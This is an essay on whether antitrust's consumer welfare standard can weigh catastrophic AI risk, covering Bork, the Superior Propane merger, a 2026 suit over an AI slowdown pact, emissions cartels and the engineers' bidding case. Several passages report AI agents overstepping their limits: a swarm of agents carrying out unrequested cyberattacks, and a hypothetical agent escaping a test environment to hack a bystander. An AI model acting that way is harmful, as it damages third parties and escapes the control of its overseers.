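# Can the Consumer Welfare Standard Account for Catastrophic AI Risk?

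## What the consumer welfare standard counts and whom it leaves out

Antitrust law, which most of the world calls competition law, limits how companies can escape competition. They may not agree with rivals on prices, unfairly shut rivals out of a market, or buy so many rivals that customers have nowhere else to buy. For more than forty years, US courts and enforcement agencies have judged such conduct mainly by the consumer welfare standard, under which they consider how it affects buyers in the relevant market through price, output, quality and innovation.

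Artificial intelligence (AI) poses a problem that the designers of the consumer welfare standard did not have in mind. A few companies, the frontier developers, train the most capable AI models. Many researchers, including some who work for these companies, think such models carry catastrophic risk, meaning a chance of mass death or of damage far beyond what the responsible firm could pay for. Rival developers might lower the risk through a slowdown agreement, in which they promise one another to delay training or releasing more capable models. Their customers would then wait longer for better products, which is a loss under the consumer welfare standard. Any gain in safety would go mostly to people who are not their customers.

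### What antitrust law forbids

The Sherman Act of 1890, the oldest federal antitrust law, bans agreements in restraint of trade (section 1) and monopolization (section 2). The Clayton Act of 1914 added a ban on mergers that may substantially lessen competition. Neither act makes a high price illegal in itself. A company that wins a monopoly with a better product may charge as much as customers will pay, because a plaintiff has to prove exclusionary conduct as well as monopoly power. Glick, Lozada and Bush (2026), in *The Consumer Welfare Standard and the Protect Competition Standard*, trace that requirement to the *Alcoa* decision of 1945. Antitrust law also does not punish a company for making something dangerous, which is left to safety regulators and the law of damages.

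Courts either condemn an agreement between rivals automatically or examine its effects. They apply the per se rule to price fixing, bid rigging and the division of markets. Under this rule, the defendants lose once the plaintiff proves that the agreement exists, and the court hears no evidence about its effects. The Supreme Court gave the rule its strong form in *Socony-Vacuum* in 1940, and Glick and colleagues note that it would prohibit even an agreement that made buyers better off. Supporters of the consumer welfare standard defend the rule as a sensible shortcut. They argue that rivals who merely fix a price do not combine factories, staff or research, so there is no obvious source of savings and looking for one would usually waste the court's time. When the cooperation creates something, such as a product that none of the members could offer alone, judges tend to set the per se rule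 aside and examine the effects.

Courts judge other agreements under the rule of reason, which the Supreme Court described in three steps in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018). The plaintiff must first prove that the restraint has a substantial anticompetitive effect "that harms consumers in the relevant market". The defendant can then respond by showing a procompetitive rationale, a reason to think the restraint also helps competition. If the defendant does so, the plaintiff can still win by showing that less restrictive means could reasonably have achieved the same benefit. Some courts then weigh the remaining harm against the remaining benefit, though few cases get that far.

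A court reviewing a slowdown agreement would first have to choose between these treatments, and under the per se rule it would never consider safety. The rule of reason is more generous, but it counts only harm to buyers in the relevant market and benefits to competition. In *Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), the Supreme Court refused to let gains outside a market excuse the loss of competition inside it.

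### How consumer welfare became the test

The antitrust statutes do not mention consumer welfare. For decades judges read them as serving several goals, including low prices, the survival of small businesses and the dispersal of private economic power. In the 1960s and 1970s, economists and lawyers of the Chicago School argued for a single goal that economic analysis could measure. Their argument reached the courts through *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978) by Robert Bork, then a law professor and later a federal judge.

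The Supreme Court quoted Bork within a year. *Reiter v. Sonotone* (1979) decided the narrow question of whether shoppers who had overpaid for hearing aids could sue for damages, but the Court also wrote, in Bork's phrase, that Congress had designed the Sherman Act as a "consumer welfare prescription". *Wither the Consumer Welfare Standard?*, a speech by Douglas Ginsburg, a federal appeals judge who defends the standard, treats that sentence as the moment of adoption and calls the result a hard-won victory for economic rationality. Ginsburg counts about half a dozen precedents that the Court overruled to keep to the new view. For example, the Court used to automatically condemn any manufacturer that set minimum prices for its retailers, but since 2007 it has judged such arrangements under the rule of reason.

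The phrase "consumer welfare" caught on, but Bork's meaning is not entirely clear, because two economic measures could fit it. Consumer surplus is the most that buyers would have paid minus what they do pay, so someone willing to pay $15 for a $10 item has a surplus of $5. Total welfare is consumer surplus plus producers' profit. The two measures differ in how they treat money that moves from buyers to sellers. A price rise that moves a dollar from a customer to a shareholder lowers consumer surplus by a dollar but does not change total welfare.

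Glick and colleagues report a consensus that Bork meant consumer surplus by "consumer welfare", but the passages they quote suggest he meant something closer to total welfare. He wrote that consumer welfare was "merely another term for the wealth of the nation", had argued in 1965 that antitrust should pursue "wealth maximization", and used the name "consumer welfare calculus" for a diagram that includes profits. Moving money from consumers to producers reduces consumer surplus but does not in itself reduce a nation's wealth. The word "consumer" was therefore a poor label for what these passages describe, though Glick and colleagues are right that Bork's book is hard to interpret.

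American practice kept the term "consumer welfare" and mostly used it in its everyday sense. Under the federal agencies' 2010 merger guidelines, cost savings could justify an otherwise harmful merger only if they would probably be enough to reverse the harm to customers in the relevant market, for instance by preventing a price rise. Most antitrust agencies elsewhere have also adopted some version of the standard. Its neo-Brandeisian critics, who want antitrust to protect the competitive process and disperse private power, would abandon the standard under either meaning.

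### Higher prices against lower costs

Bork borrowed the diagram from "Economics as an Antitrust Defense," a 1968 paper by the economist Oliver Williamson. Williamson analyzed a merger that gives the merged company the power to raise prices but also makes it cheaper to run.

An invented example illustrates the trade-off. Suppose several companies sell gas canisters at $10 each, which is also their cost per canister, and customers buy 100 a day. The companies merge. With no rivals left, the new company raises the price to $11, and customers cut back to 90 a day. The merger also lowers the company's cost to $9 a canister.

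The customers who still buy pay an extra dollar on each of 90 canisters, so $90 a day moves from them to the company's owners, which is the transfer. Customers no longer buy the other ten canisters, which they valued at between $10 and $11 and which were worth making at the old cost of $10 each. About $5 of surplus disappears and goes to no one, which economists call the deadweight loss. Against this loss, the company saves a dollar on each canister it still sells, or $90.

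The merger leaves buyers $95 worse off and the owners $180 better off. Total welfare rises by $85, so a judge who goes by total welfare allows the merger, while one who goes by the effect on buyers blocks it because the company kept the savings and raised the price.

The gap between the two tests is wider than the example may suggest. A saving of just six cents a canister would outweigh the $5 deadweight loss, so under the total welfare test, a cost cut of less than one percent can justify a price rise of ten percent. The deadweight loss is small because it comes only from lost sales, and the buyers who dropped out were those who valued the canisters least.

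Both sides of the argument over Bork's phrase use this model. In *Reframing the (False?) Choice Between Purchaser Welfare and Total Welfare*, Meese (2013) writes that the total-welfare camp cites it to show that savings can outweigh a price rise, while the buyers' camp cites it to show what buyers lose. Meese adds that the choice between the two standards often makes no difference, since most business conduct is either good by both measures or bad by both. The choice matters when conduct raises prices but also cuts costs.

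### Superior Propane

Canada had a case of exactly that sort, under a statute that required judges to publicly weigh a merger's gains against its harms. Section 96 of its Competition Act, which dated from 1986, barred the Competition Tribunal from blocking a merger if the gains in efficiency would be "greater than", and would "offset", the effects of the lost competition. On December 7, 1998, Superior Propane bought ICG Propane, combining the country's two largest propane distributors. The Commissioner of Competition, who enforces the Act, applied the same day to have the merger dissolved.

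The last judgment in the case, the Federal Court of Appeal's *Canada (Commissioner of Competition) v. Superior Propane Inc* (2003), gives the figures in Canadian dollars per year. The merger would save $29.2 million. Higher prices would cause a deadweight loss of $3 million, and cuts to products and services that ICG had offered could raise that to $6 million. The merger would also transfer $40.5 million from buyers to shareholders.

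The transfer dwarfs the $3 million for a reason that L. Schwartz, one of the Tribunal's members, put as a formula:

deadweight loss ≈ (percentage price increase)² × elasticity of demand × sales ÷ 2

Elasticity is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by one percent. For residential customers, the Commissioner assumed a price rise of 11 percent and an elasticity of 1.5. The formula gives a deadweight loss of about 0.9 percent of sales. The transfer is much larger, at 9.2 percent of sales, because calculating it does not involve squaring the price rise. The outcome of any case with a moderate price rise is therefore likely to depend on whether transfers count.

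In August 2000 the Tribunal found that the merger would substantially lessen competition in many local markets, but allowed it to stand. Its majority applied the total surplus standard, the Canadian term for total welfare. Under that standard, the transfer from consumers to producers was neutral, and the efficiency gains of $29.2 million exceeded the losses of $6 million.

The Commissioner appealed and won. In *Canada (Commissioner of Competition) v. Superior Propane Inc* (2001), the Federal Court of Appeal held that the "effects" in section 96 could not mean deadweight loss alone. The Act's statement of purpose mentions competitive prices for consumers and a fair chance for small and medium-sized businesses, so the Tribunal had to consider those as well. The judges declined to prescribe a method, but they spoke well of one proposed by Professor Townley, an economist who testified for the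 Commissioner.

Townley's idea was to find the point at which the merger would break even. Count every dollar that shareholders gain as one, give every dollar that buyers lose a weight *w*, and solve:

(29.2 + 40.5) − *w* × (40.5 + 3) = 0

Anyone who thinks a dollar matters at least about 1.6 times as much to propane buyers as to Superior's shareholders should want the merger undone. Townley did not claim to know, as an economist, the right weight.

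The Tribunal did not know how to weight gains and losses across incomes either, and its second ruling, *The Commissioner of Competition v. Superior Propane Inc* (2002), looked for a social consensus in the tax system. For instance, a lowest tax rate of 20 percent and a highest of 50 percent might imply that a poor person's dollar deserves 2.5 times the weight of a rich person's. But Canadian taxes overall were roughly proportional to income, which suggested a weight below 1.6. It also mattered who bought the propane. About 90 percent went to businesses, some of which could pass the price increase on to their own customers. Among households, 4.7 percent of the poorest fifth bought bottled propane, compared with 29.1 percent of the richest fifth, and some of Superior's residential customers used it to heat swimming pools.

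The Competition Tribunal counted only the part of the transfer that it could call socially adverse, which was the extra cost to low-income households. The 102,465 low-income households among the buyers spent $277 a year each, and the extra cost was 9.2 percent of their combined spending, or $2.6 million. The savings were larger than even twice that amount, so the Tribunal again allowed the merger. The Federal Court of Appeal upheld the result in January 2003. One judge dissented in part because the merged company would have between 96 and 100 percent of the market in places such as Sudbury and Thunder Bay, and the judge thought no efficiency gain could justify a monopoly.

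| How much of the $40.5 million transfer counts | Total harm ($ million a year) | Savings ($ million a year) | Merger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (total welfare) | 6.0 | 29.2 | stands |
| Low-income households' share, $2.6 million | 8.6 | 29.2 | stands |
| The same share at double weight | 11.2 | 29.2 | stands |
| All of it (consumer surplus) | 46.5 | 29.2 | falls |

The merger would have failed once about $23 million of the transfer, a little under three-fifths of it, was counted. Evidence about propane could not have settled whether that much should count. The American approach would have been stricter than any row in the table, since even the last row credits the company with savings it keeps. Under the 2010 guidelines, the first question would have been whether customers would pay more, and on the Tribunal's findings they would have.

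The Competition Tribunal admitted that its attempt to make the two sides comparable had "not been totally successful". It also quoted an economist's warning to Parliament that the provision required a value judgment but gave no guidance on how to make it.

On December 15, 2023, Parliament repealed the section 96 defence through the Affordable Housing and Groceries Act (*An Act to amend the Excise Tax Act and the Competition Act*, 2023). The Act also repealed a parallel exception for agreements between competitors, with effect a year later. Canadian companies can no longer save an anticompetitive merger or agreement by proving that its efficiencies exceed the harm to competition. *Legislative Summary of Bill C-56* (Fan and Malo, 2024) describes section 96 as a long-standing source of contention. Many people the government consulted felt that a competition statute should not permit any anticompetitive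 deals, and that competition itself brings efficiency in the longer run.

### People outside the market

The years of argument over whose dollar counts concerned only people who paid for propane, directly or through the price of something else, or who earned money from it. The Competition Tribunal wrote that Townley's variables (the savings, the transfer and the deadweight loss) would in principle "completely describe all of the effects on economic efficiency and on consumer welfare". The appeal court's longer list also included small businesses. The calculation would still have left out a family living next to a propane depot, no matter how much the merger raised or lowered the risk of an explosion.

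An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who are not party to a transaction. A bystander here is someone harmed by a product they neither buy nor sell. Williamson's model leaves bystanders out. Meese points out that people who use the model assume, often without saying so, that the merger has no impact beyond the relevant market. He objects on behalf of other buyers, because savings in one industry free up labor and materials for the rest of the economy, and a high price today may attract new competitors and so help later customers. Glick and colleagues make a similar point about workers, whose gains from being paid more than the least they would accept are missing from the diagram. These buyers and workers all take part in some market, whereas a bystander may have no dealings with anyone involved.

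This omission can reverse a verdict. In the gas canister example, the company might save its dollar by skipping a safety inspection, exposing the neighbors to an expected loss of $1.50 per canister, or $135 a day. Total welfare, as usually measured, would still rise by $85 a day, even though society as a whole would lose $50. If competition forced the company to pass the saving on through a lower price, the measured result would look even better, because consumer surplus would also rise.

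Total welfare analysis leaves out harm to bystanders more out of measurement habit than on principle. It rests on the Kaldor-Hicks criterion, which approves a change if the winners gain enough that they could compensate the losers. The losers need not be customers, so an analyst who can estimate the harm to bystanders can subtract it, and some economists do.

Consumer surplus is harder to extend to bystanders, because they are not consumers of the product, and a test that counted them equally would be a different test. Consumer surplus can reflect danger to the buyers themselves. People pay less for a car that may catch fire with them inside it, so the danger shows up as poor quality. A catastrophe would kill customers along with everybody else, but one person's subscription to an AI service hardly changes that person's own chance of dying in a disaster. Even a frightened customer has little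 reason to pay less for the service, so the fear barely affects demand or the consumer surplus measured from it.

AI can cause external harm without causing a catastrophe. Suppose a developer is testing how well an AI agent can hack, and the agent escapes the test environment and breaks into the computers of a company that has never bought anything from the developer. That company has to pay for the repairs, but the developer's customers still get the same product at the same price, so a study of their market would find nothing wrong.

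Bystanders who suffer ordinary harm from a company's activities can often sue, and the prospect of paying damages gives the company some reason to take care. Catastrophic risk weakens that incentive because a firm can lose no more than it owns, and a disaster on the scale that worries AI researchers might both bankrupt the firm and shut down the courts. Much of the expected harm therefore falls on bystanders, and neither the product's price nor the firm's profit reflects it.

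Whether the consumer welfare standard *can* account for such a risk depends on whether a court will treat safety as part of a product's quality, whether it will consider evidence about people outside the market, and whether anyone can defensibly quantify a disaster that has not happened. Whether the standard *should* account for the risk depends on who ought to do the weighing. Ginsburg reviews goals that reformers would like to add to antitrust, including environmental protection, and finds none of the proposals practical. The Canadian Tribunal had members with economic expertise and years to deliberate, yet it struggled to compare two sums of money in the propane trade. One can consistently believe that total welfare ought to include the risk of catastrophe and that a judge in an antitrust case is the wrong person to estimate it.

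## Buist v. Anthropic: slower AI progress pleaded as consumer harm

On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* accuse the four frontier developers of agreeing to improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to. They ask the court to treat slower AI progress as an injury to consumers.

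### Amodei's essay and the replies

The suit grew out of an essay that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published on September 12. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing disasters can keep up.

Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for, including one on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attacks did little economic damage, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

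The essay proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, and Anthropic promised to do this whether or not others did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei wrote that some forms of the second step were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He wrote that the government did not have to join the companies' talks but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press).

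*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each publicly agreed with Amodei's proposals. Altman also said OpenAI would match Anthropic's promise on evaluators, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). He differed from Amodei on the waiver, writing that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but that "we do not believe we need to wait for an anti-trust exemption" to begin.

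### Was there an agreement?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers only agreements, so any of the four companies may slow down on its own, and the plaintiffs have to prove that the companies agreed to do so. They rely almost entirely on what the executives said in public. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports no leaked emails, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes in the complaint. The complaint's second paragraph describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". On this reading, Amodei's essay was an offer and the other executives' replies were acceptances.

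The plaintiffs also use the request for a waiver to argue that the companies must have known they were coordinating, since they asked whether it was lawful, and that they intended to, since they went ahead. Amodei had acknowledged that some coordination might be illegal without a waiver. Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI would not wait, and the next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun several weeks earlier.

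The same events can be read more innocently, since executives can endorse an idea without promising one another anything. Amodei said that limits on the rate of progress would require government support, which suggests that he was not offering competitors such limits then and there. Altman's refusal to wait and Lehane's several weeks of joint work may both have concerned evaluators and safety standards. Rivals can discuss how to test a model for dangerous abilities without deciding when to release the next one. If the case depends on what the companies said to one another in private, the plaintiffs will need documents that they did not have when they sued.

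A slowdown agreement that worked would be much easier to prove. Felstead (2026) points out that the features that make a pause effective, such as commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, also establish an agreement and its terms. The paper, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, written three months before the lawsuit, examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers stop work on similar models. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is little basis for an antitrust claim, but companies that fear losing ground may not stop. If the companies sign a formal agreement, they risk condemnation under the per se rule. Separate contracts between each company and a common auditor would be easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still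 hold back another company's product.

The plaintiffs do not allege that the companies made up their fears. Their lead attorney, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies control its safety. The plaintiffs object to competitors deciding the pace of AI progress among themselves, but say they do not mind the companies asking Congress for regulation, or even for an antitrust exemption. A sincere motive would not help the companies much if the court applied the per se rule.

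Legislation would avoid the problem because, as Felstead notes, companies that obey a binding legal limit are not conspiring. In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a possible law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors. He also listed steps that Anthropic was taking alone, which require no agreement.

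### What the subscribers say they lost

The four named plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that they are in Florida and California. They want to represent a nationwide class of other paid subscribers and seek an injunction and triple damages. Their central claim is that an agreement to keep progress "slower than competition would otherwise produce" harms consumers, because a subscription is worth less when the product improves more slowly.

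The claim fits the consumer welfare standard well. A subscriber who pays the same $20 a month for a worse model than competition would have delivered has in effect faced a price increase. The claim also draws support from a long line of cases that treat agreements to limit output as equivalent to price fixing. Felstead argues that a coordinated pause has the form of an output restriction, since competitors agree to stop developing and releasing products. He quotes the Supreme Court's explanation in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) that courts condemn price fixing and output limits automatically because "the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high". The companies could reply that they have only delayed the next improvement and have not cut output, since they may be selling more AI than ever.

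The loss would be harder to quantify. Suppose that a better model would have been worth an extra $5 a month to each subscriber at the same price, and that the agreement delays it by six months. Each subscriber loses $30, so ten million subscribers lose $300 million, which the court would triple to $900 million. To prove such a loss, the plaintiffs would have to show which models each company would have released without any agreement, when it would have released them, and what the difference was worth to customers. They sued six days after the essay, so any agreement made on the day of the essay had hardly had time to delay a product. An injunction suits such an early complaint better, because federal law lets a private plaintiff seek one against a threatened loss.

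This sum leaves out most of the people whom a slowdown would affect. Users of the free versions would also wait for better models, but they are not in the proposed class. The sum also excludes bystanders, on whose behalf the companies say they want to slow down. If the disaster is Amodei's botnet and it would cost $300 billion, cutting its probability by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth as much as the subscribers' $300 million. A bigger cut would make the delay worthwhile, at least if the delay harmed only the subscribers. But a bystander who might be spared a disaster has no claim to bring, so bystanders' safety would enter the case only if the companies raised it as a defense and the court agreed to consider it.

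### The case for faster innovation

Courts and economists have good reason to presume that buyers gain when rivals race to improve their products. A higher price reduces buyers' surplus, while an agreement that keeps a new product off the market eliminates all the surplus they would have had from it. William Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated that innovators kept only about 2 percent of the value their innovations created in the second half of the twentieth century, and that most of the rest went to consumers. If companies capture so little of the value they create, they probably innovate too little already, and an agreement to innovate less would worsen the shortfall.

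Competition in innovation sometimes helps bystanders too. In January 1969, the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association*, alleging that the carmakers had agreed since 1953 not to compete in developing or installing equipment that reduces smog. They shared patents and allegedly agreed that none would install a new device before the others. The government said they could have equipped 1962 models nationwide with a device that captures engine fumes, but agreed to wait until 1963. It also alleged that in 1964 they agreed to try to delay exhaust controls in California until the 1967 model year. They installed controls for the 1966 model year only after the state approved devices made by other companies.

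The carmakers settled in October 1969 without admitting anything. The suit was civil, so there was no fine. The settlement banned them from agreeing to delay pollution controls and required them to license existing patents on the equipment for free.

People who breathed the air in Los Angeles had more to gain from this case than people who bought cars. One driver's smog device makes almost no difference to the air that driver breathes, so few buyers would have paid much for it. On a strict reading of the consumer welfare standard, buyers might even have benefited from the delay, since the devices added to the cost of a car. The government did not need to settle whether the delay hurt buyers, because more competition would have served the public either way. But when farmers who blamed smog for crop damage sued the carmakers under antitrust law, a federal appeals court rejected their claim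 for damages in 1973 because they were not part of the market that the alleged agreement had restrained.

German carmakers did something similar with diesel engines. Diesel exhaust contains nitrogen oxides, which are harmful to breathe. A car can remove most of them by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust, and using more AdBlue removes more of them. But the AdBlue tank takes up space, and somebody has to refill it. From 2009 to 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, discussed the technology at regular technical meetings. The European Commission found that they had agreed on the sizes of the tanks and on how far a car should go between refills, and had reached a common understanding of average AdBlue consumption. Each company could then be confident that the others would not clean exhaust any better than the law required.

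In July 2021, the Commission fined the Volkswagen group about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. All the companies admitted their part. The Commission had never before condemned a cartel that restricted only technical development, without fixing prices or dividing markets, so it reduced the fines by 20 percent. It also told the companies which kinds of cooperation were acceptable, such as agreeing on a common design for the tank's filler opening.

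The decision matters for AI because the EU treaty expressly prohibits agreements that "limit or control" technical development, as a slowdown agreement seems to do. A waiver from the US government would not change European law, and Constantin notes that Europe "has nobody to ask" for one.

But the carmakers delayed equipment that would have reduced the harm from their cars. In a slowdown agreement, AI companies would delay more capable models, which Amodei considers the source of the danger, and use the time to develop safeguards. An agreement among AI companies not to test their models more thoroughly than the law requires would be closer to the emissions cases. Someone who looks only at the rate of product improvement would object to both agreements, even though the slowdown might protect bystanders and the limit on testing would expose them to harm.

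The emissions cases give a reason to distrust the AI companies, however, because competitors who meet to discuss safety may agree to do as little as they can get away with. The American carmakers presented their patent sharing as a public-spirited way to spread pollution controls, but the government alleged that they used it to delay those controls.

### When it pays to wait

Whether a slower pace is better for society depends partly on how people learn about the dangers of a new technology. *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024), models an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that is more productive and improves faster. At first nobody knows whether the new technology will cause a disaster, but the longer it goes without one, the more confident people can be that it is safe. A disaster does more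 damage when more sectors use the new technology, and some of those sectors may be unable to switch back.

Acemoglu and Lensman find that society should adopt the technology gradually, usually starting slowly and then speeding up, because waiting lets people learn before they commit. Unregulated companies adopt it too quickly if they do not bear the full cost of a disaster. A uniform tax on the technology across sectors helps, but it generally does not produce the best outcome because some sectors are riskier than others.

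One of their results is that faster improvement can be a reason to adopt a technology *more slowly*, if the damage it could do is large and grows with its productivity. Faster improvement brings larger benefits, but it also makes a disaster more damaging. Amodei's worry about a more capable swarm with the same faults has the same structure.

Joshua Gans (2025) shows in *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that the case for delay depends on how people learn about harms. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn as time passes, however little they use the technology. Gans considers the possibility that people learn about harms only by using AI in the real world. They then learn nothing by waiting, and faster adoption is generally better because it reveals problems sooner. The argument is stronger if people can abandon the technology when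 they discover a problem.

This example, which is not from either paper, shows how these conditions interact. A product would bring a benefit of 10 a year for two years, but there is a one in ten chance that it has a hidden flaw that causes harm of 80 in each year of use. The average harm is therefore 8 a year, which leaves an average net benefit of 2. People can discover the flaw within a year, in one case through research without a launch and in the other only by using the product. If they learn whether the product is safe before they launch it, or can withdraw it when they find the flaw, the second year is worth 9 on average, because there is a nine in ten chance of a benefit of 10.

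| What reveals the flaw | Can people withdraw the product? | Launch now (flaw costs 80) | Wait a year (flaw costs 80) | Launch now (flaw costs 200) | Wait a year (flaw costs 200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Yes | 11 | 9 | −1 | 9 |
| Research | No | 4 | 9 | −20 | 9 |
| Use only | Yes | 11 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Use only | No | 4 | 2 | −20 | 0 |

With the smaller flaw, waiting is better only if research can find the flaw and people cannot withdraw the product after launch. With the larger flaw, waiting is always better than launching now. The zeros mean that if only use can reveal the larger flaw, never launching the product is better than launching it to everyone at once. A small trial might do better still. If a tenth of the customers try the product for a year and everyone gets it once it proves safe, the average gain is 8. But the trial helps only if the flaw shows up on a small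 scale and the damage doesn't spread beyond the trial, which is doubtful for an AI system that can break out of a test environment.

AI fits neither assumption about learning perfectly. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones, which is close to Gans's point. But he calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" that researchers could spend an extra year or two studying. If he is right, researchers can now do much of the learning without a new model. But they learned what a swarm of agents might do because OpenAI had built and run one, and more capable models may fail in ways that today's models do not.

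The reversibility of a release is also hard to judge. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off for customers, but it cannot undo what the model has already done. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone with a copy can keep running it. A botnet might be just as hard to shut down.

Acemoglu and Lensman ask what would be best for society as a whole, as does Gans, but AI companies have their own interests, so neither paper is an argument for letting them set the pace together. Amodei wrote that coordination would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That may be the only way to get rivals to slow down, since none of them wants to fall behind, but a cartel offers its members the same thing. The papers also concern how quickly people should adopt a technology, while a slowdown agreement affects how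 quickly companies develop it, so the papers' results apply only in part.

### What a delay would cost other people

Waiting can harm bystanders too. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. Patients would not need a subscription to benefit from such cures. Amodei's November essay also describes AI as one of the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or misuse, so a slowdown could leave bystanders less protected. He rejects a full pause partly because people would lose AI's benefits, and partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

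These harms can be as large as the risks a slowdown would reduce. About 60 million people die each year. If more capable AI would eventually prevent one in a hundred of those deaths, a one-year delay in reaching that point would lead to about 600,000 more deaths. A disaster that killed everyone would cause about 8 billion deaths, so a year's delay would save lives on balance if it lowered the chance of such a disaster by more than about 0.0075 percentage points, or 1 in 13,000. Nobody can measure a change in risk that small, and courts would have trouble with much larger ones. The plaintiffs in *Buist* leave out both the people a slowdown might save and the patients who might die because of it.

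## National Society of Professional Engineers: safety as a defence and as product quality

If the companies in *Buist* argue that slower AI progress is safer, the plaintiffs can cite the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The engineers argued that competition over fees would lead to dangerous buildings. O'Keefe (2021), in *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, notes that this closely resembles the argument that AI developers who race one another will spend too little on safety. The Court held that it did not need to decide whether the engineers were right.

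### The ban on competitive bidding

The National Society of Professional Engineers had 69,000 members, about 12,000 of whom worked as consultants on projects such as bridges, airports and factories. From 1964, its code of ethics barred them from quoting a price until the client had chosen an engineer based on background and reputation. A client who disliked the fee could drop the engineer and start again with another, but could not compare two offers side by side. If a client insisted on bids, the engineer had to withdraw.

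The government sued in 1972, and the society defended the rule as a safety measure. It argued that engineers who win work with low bids will be tempted to skimp on testing and calculation, which are expensive. This argument had some force because engineers' fees made up only about 5 percent of construction costs, while their choices of systems and equipment accounted for 50 to 80 percent. A client who saved money on the engineer could easily lose more on the building.

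The trial court made no finding on whether competitive bidding had ever led to unsafe work, because it thought the rule was illegal either way. The Supreme Court took the case to decide whether the trial court should have considered the question, and held that it did not have to.

Under the rule of reason, the Court wrote, judges ask only whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition. The engineers' rule could protect the public only by keeping fees above what bidding would have produced, so their defense confirmed the government's case. The Court accepted that competition might lead some suppliers to sell defective products, and that a client might sensibly prefer a trusted engineer to a cheap one, but the society had made that choice for every client. The Sherman Act rests on the presumption that when buyers can choose among offers, they get a better deal on "all elements of a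 bargain—quality, service, safety, and durability" as well as on price. The Court would not hear evidence that engineering was an exception. Badly made cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can also kill people, and the Court thought that exempting dangerous products would amount to repealing the statute.

Anyone who thinks an industry is unsuited to competition can ask Congress for an exemption, as farm cooperatives and insurers had done with success. Congress had also told federal agencies to choose engineers by much the same method as the society's. The Court held that this did not help the engineers, because one buyer's decision not to compare prices does not entitle sellers to impose that decision on all other buyers. By that reasoning, a hospital could refuse to buy from AI companies that release new models too quickly, but the companies could not agree among themselves to slow their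 releases and so make that decision for all buyers.

The Court left the society free to propose a narrower rule against deceptively low bids. Two justices, Harry Blackmun and William Rehnquist, would also have left open whether a profession could justify a rule by benefits other than competition. They still voted against the engineers, because the ban applied even when a client had given several engineers complete information about the project. A pause that applied only to models that had failed a test for dangerous abilities would be less open to the objection that it was too broad, but the majority's reasoning would still be a problem.

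NSPE's *Engineering Ethics and Antitrust Law* (2025) reports that the society deleted the rule. It also notes that the Supreme Court relied on the case in 2021, when the NCAA tried to defend limits on benefits for college athletes, and that the Court again directed those seeking exceptions to Congress.

### Would better evidence have helped?

The engineers never proved that low bids made buildings unsafe. Two later cases suggest that proof would probably not have saved them.

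The U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Trade Commission v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986) concerned a group of Indiana dentists who refused to send X-rays to insurers. Insurers had started asking for X-rays to check whether a cheaper treatment would do. The dentists formed their federation in 1976. It had fewer than 100 members, but they included nearly all the dental specialists in the Anderson area. The dentists said they were protecting patients, because an X-ray alone is a poor basis for a diagnosis and an insurer that relied on one might refuse to pay for treatment that a patient needed.

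The justices unanimously rejected this defense. In their view, the dentists were repeating the engineers' argument that customers with more information would make dangerous choices. The evidence was also weak, since the dentists had not identified any patient whom the insurers' reviews had harmed. The Court added that insurers had reason to care about patients because they competed for the employers and unions that bought coverage. O'Keefe quotes the legal scholars Einer Elhauge and Damien Geradin, who find this point debatable because an insurer can also make money by refusing claims it should pay.

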